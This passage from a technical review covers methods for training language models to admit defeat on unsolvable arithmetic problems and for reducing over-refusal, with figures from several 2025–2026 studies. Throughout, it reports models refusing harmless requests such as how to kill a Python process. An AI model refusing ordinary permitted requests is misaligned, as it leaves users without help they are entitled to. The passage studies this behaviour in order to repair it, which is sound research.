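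### Adding answers that a model no longer produces

If a language model has almost stopped giving a kind of answer, a trainer can write examples of it and add them to the training batch. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Quit* on models with the opposite fault from over-refusal. In ordinary use, these models almost never admitted that a problem was too hard for them. The task was to reach a target number by combining several given numbers. Even when the models were explicitly told to admit defeat, more than 80 per cent of the futile attempts on the hardest problems continued.

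Guan and colleagues scored right answers +1, admissions of defeat 0 and wrong answers −1. This reward alone gives a model little to learn from if it never admits defeat. They therefore copied each failed attempt, replaced the copy's final answer with an admission of defeat and a summary of the work so far, and added the copy to the batch with a score of 0.

In group-relative training, eight wrong answers to one problem with the same score would all have an advantage of zero. Adding eight copies converted into admissions of defeat makes the average score −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so each admission has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

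Guan and colleagues report that futile reasoning fell from 65.5 to 7.0 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6 to 1.0 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter model, with no loss of task performance. These figures combine the effects of the new reward and the added examples.

The same method could in principle reverse a habit of refusing. If 16 refusals of a harmless request score −1 and the trainer adds one helpful answer that scores +1, that answer has an advantage of +4. Guan and colleagues did not test this, and it would take more work because someone has to write the helpful answer, whereas a program can turn a failed attempt into an admission of defeat. The usual update also assumes that the model produced the answers itself, so answers from elsewhere can distort the update.

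### Repairing over-refusal

Models often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). A model that refuses may still have some chance of giving a helpful answer. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's reply to a harmless question about killing in a video game. The model refused, but "Sure" had a 0.41 per cent probability of being the first word. At that rate, the chance that at least one reply starts with "Sure" is 6 per cent with 16 samples and 88 per cent with 512. More sampling could therefore give a trainer helpful answers to reward in this case, if the replies that start with "Sure" go on to be helpful.

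Qi and colleagues changed how the model chooses words instead of retraining it. Their method runs the model with and without the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" and compares the probabilities of the next word. The difference shows which words belong to refusals. The method makes those words less likely if the two runs disagree, and more likely if they agree confidently. The table compares this with an older method that always makes them less likely. The figures are averages over test sets designed to provoke mistakes, so they are higher than in everyday use.

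| Model | Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 | Always reduce refusals | 19.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 | Adaptive | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 | None | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 | Always reduce refusals | 36.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Adaptive | 33.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 | None | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 | Always reduce refusals | 8.7% | 6.6% |
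| Qwen3 | Adaptive | 7.9% | 0.3% |

Making every refusal less likely raised the share of malicious requests let through about tenfold or more. The adaptive method barely changed that share, but it left at least half of the mistaken refusals in place and has to run the model twice for the first part of each answer.

Other repairs undo some of the safety gain. *OPIUM* (2026) reports an experiment with a refusal vector, a fixed change to a model's internal activity that makes it refuse more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. The repair raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3 per cent, above its original level, but it also raised harmful compliance to 27.5 per cent, undoing nearly three-quarters of the safety gain. In Llama 3.1, the repair raised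 full compliance with harmless requests by only two percentage points.

Retraining can target the confusion between harmless and harmful requests. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, adjusted a single layer of the model and report fewer mistaken refusals, with harmful requests still handled well. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute mistaken refusals to models learning to treat harmless wording in harmful training examples as a reason to refuse.

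Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied training in which every harmless request came with a correct, helpful answer. The updates from harmful examples pointed in similar directions and pushed the model towards refusing harmless requests too. Missing feedback can't explain these refusals, because the trainer supplied the right answers. Their method finds the main directions of the harmful updates and removes them from the updates for harmless requests. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They report relative improvements over the next-best method of up to 14 per cent on over-refusal and 1.2 per cent on safety.

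Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, encouraged a small model to explore during its reasoning. They rewarded it for considering harmful interpretations of harmful prompts while it reasoned, and separately for giving a safe final answer. They wanted the model to work out what an ambiguous request meant before deciding whether to refuse. They report that it balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size and type that they tested. An earlier version, which applied the combined reward to both the reasoning and the answer, did worse. Its harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests and made its answers less helpful.
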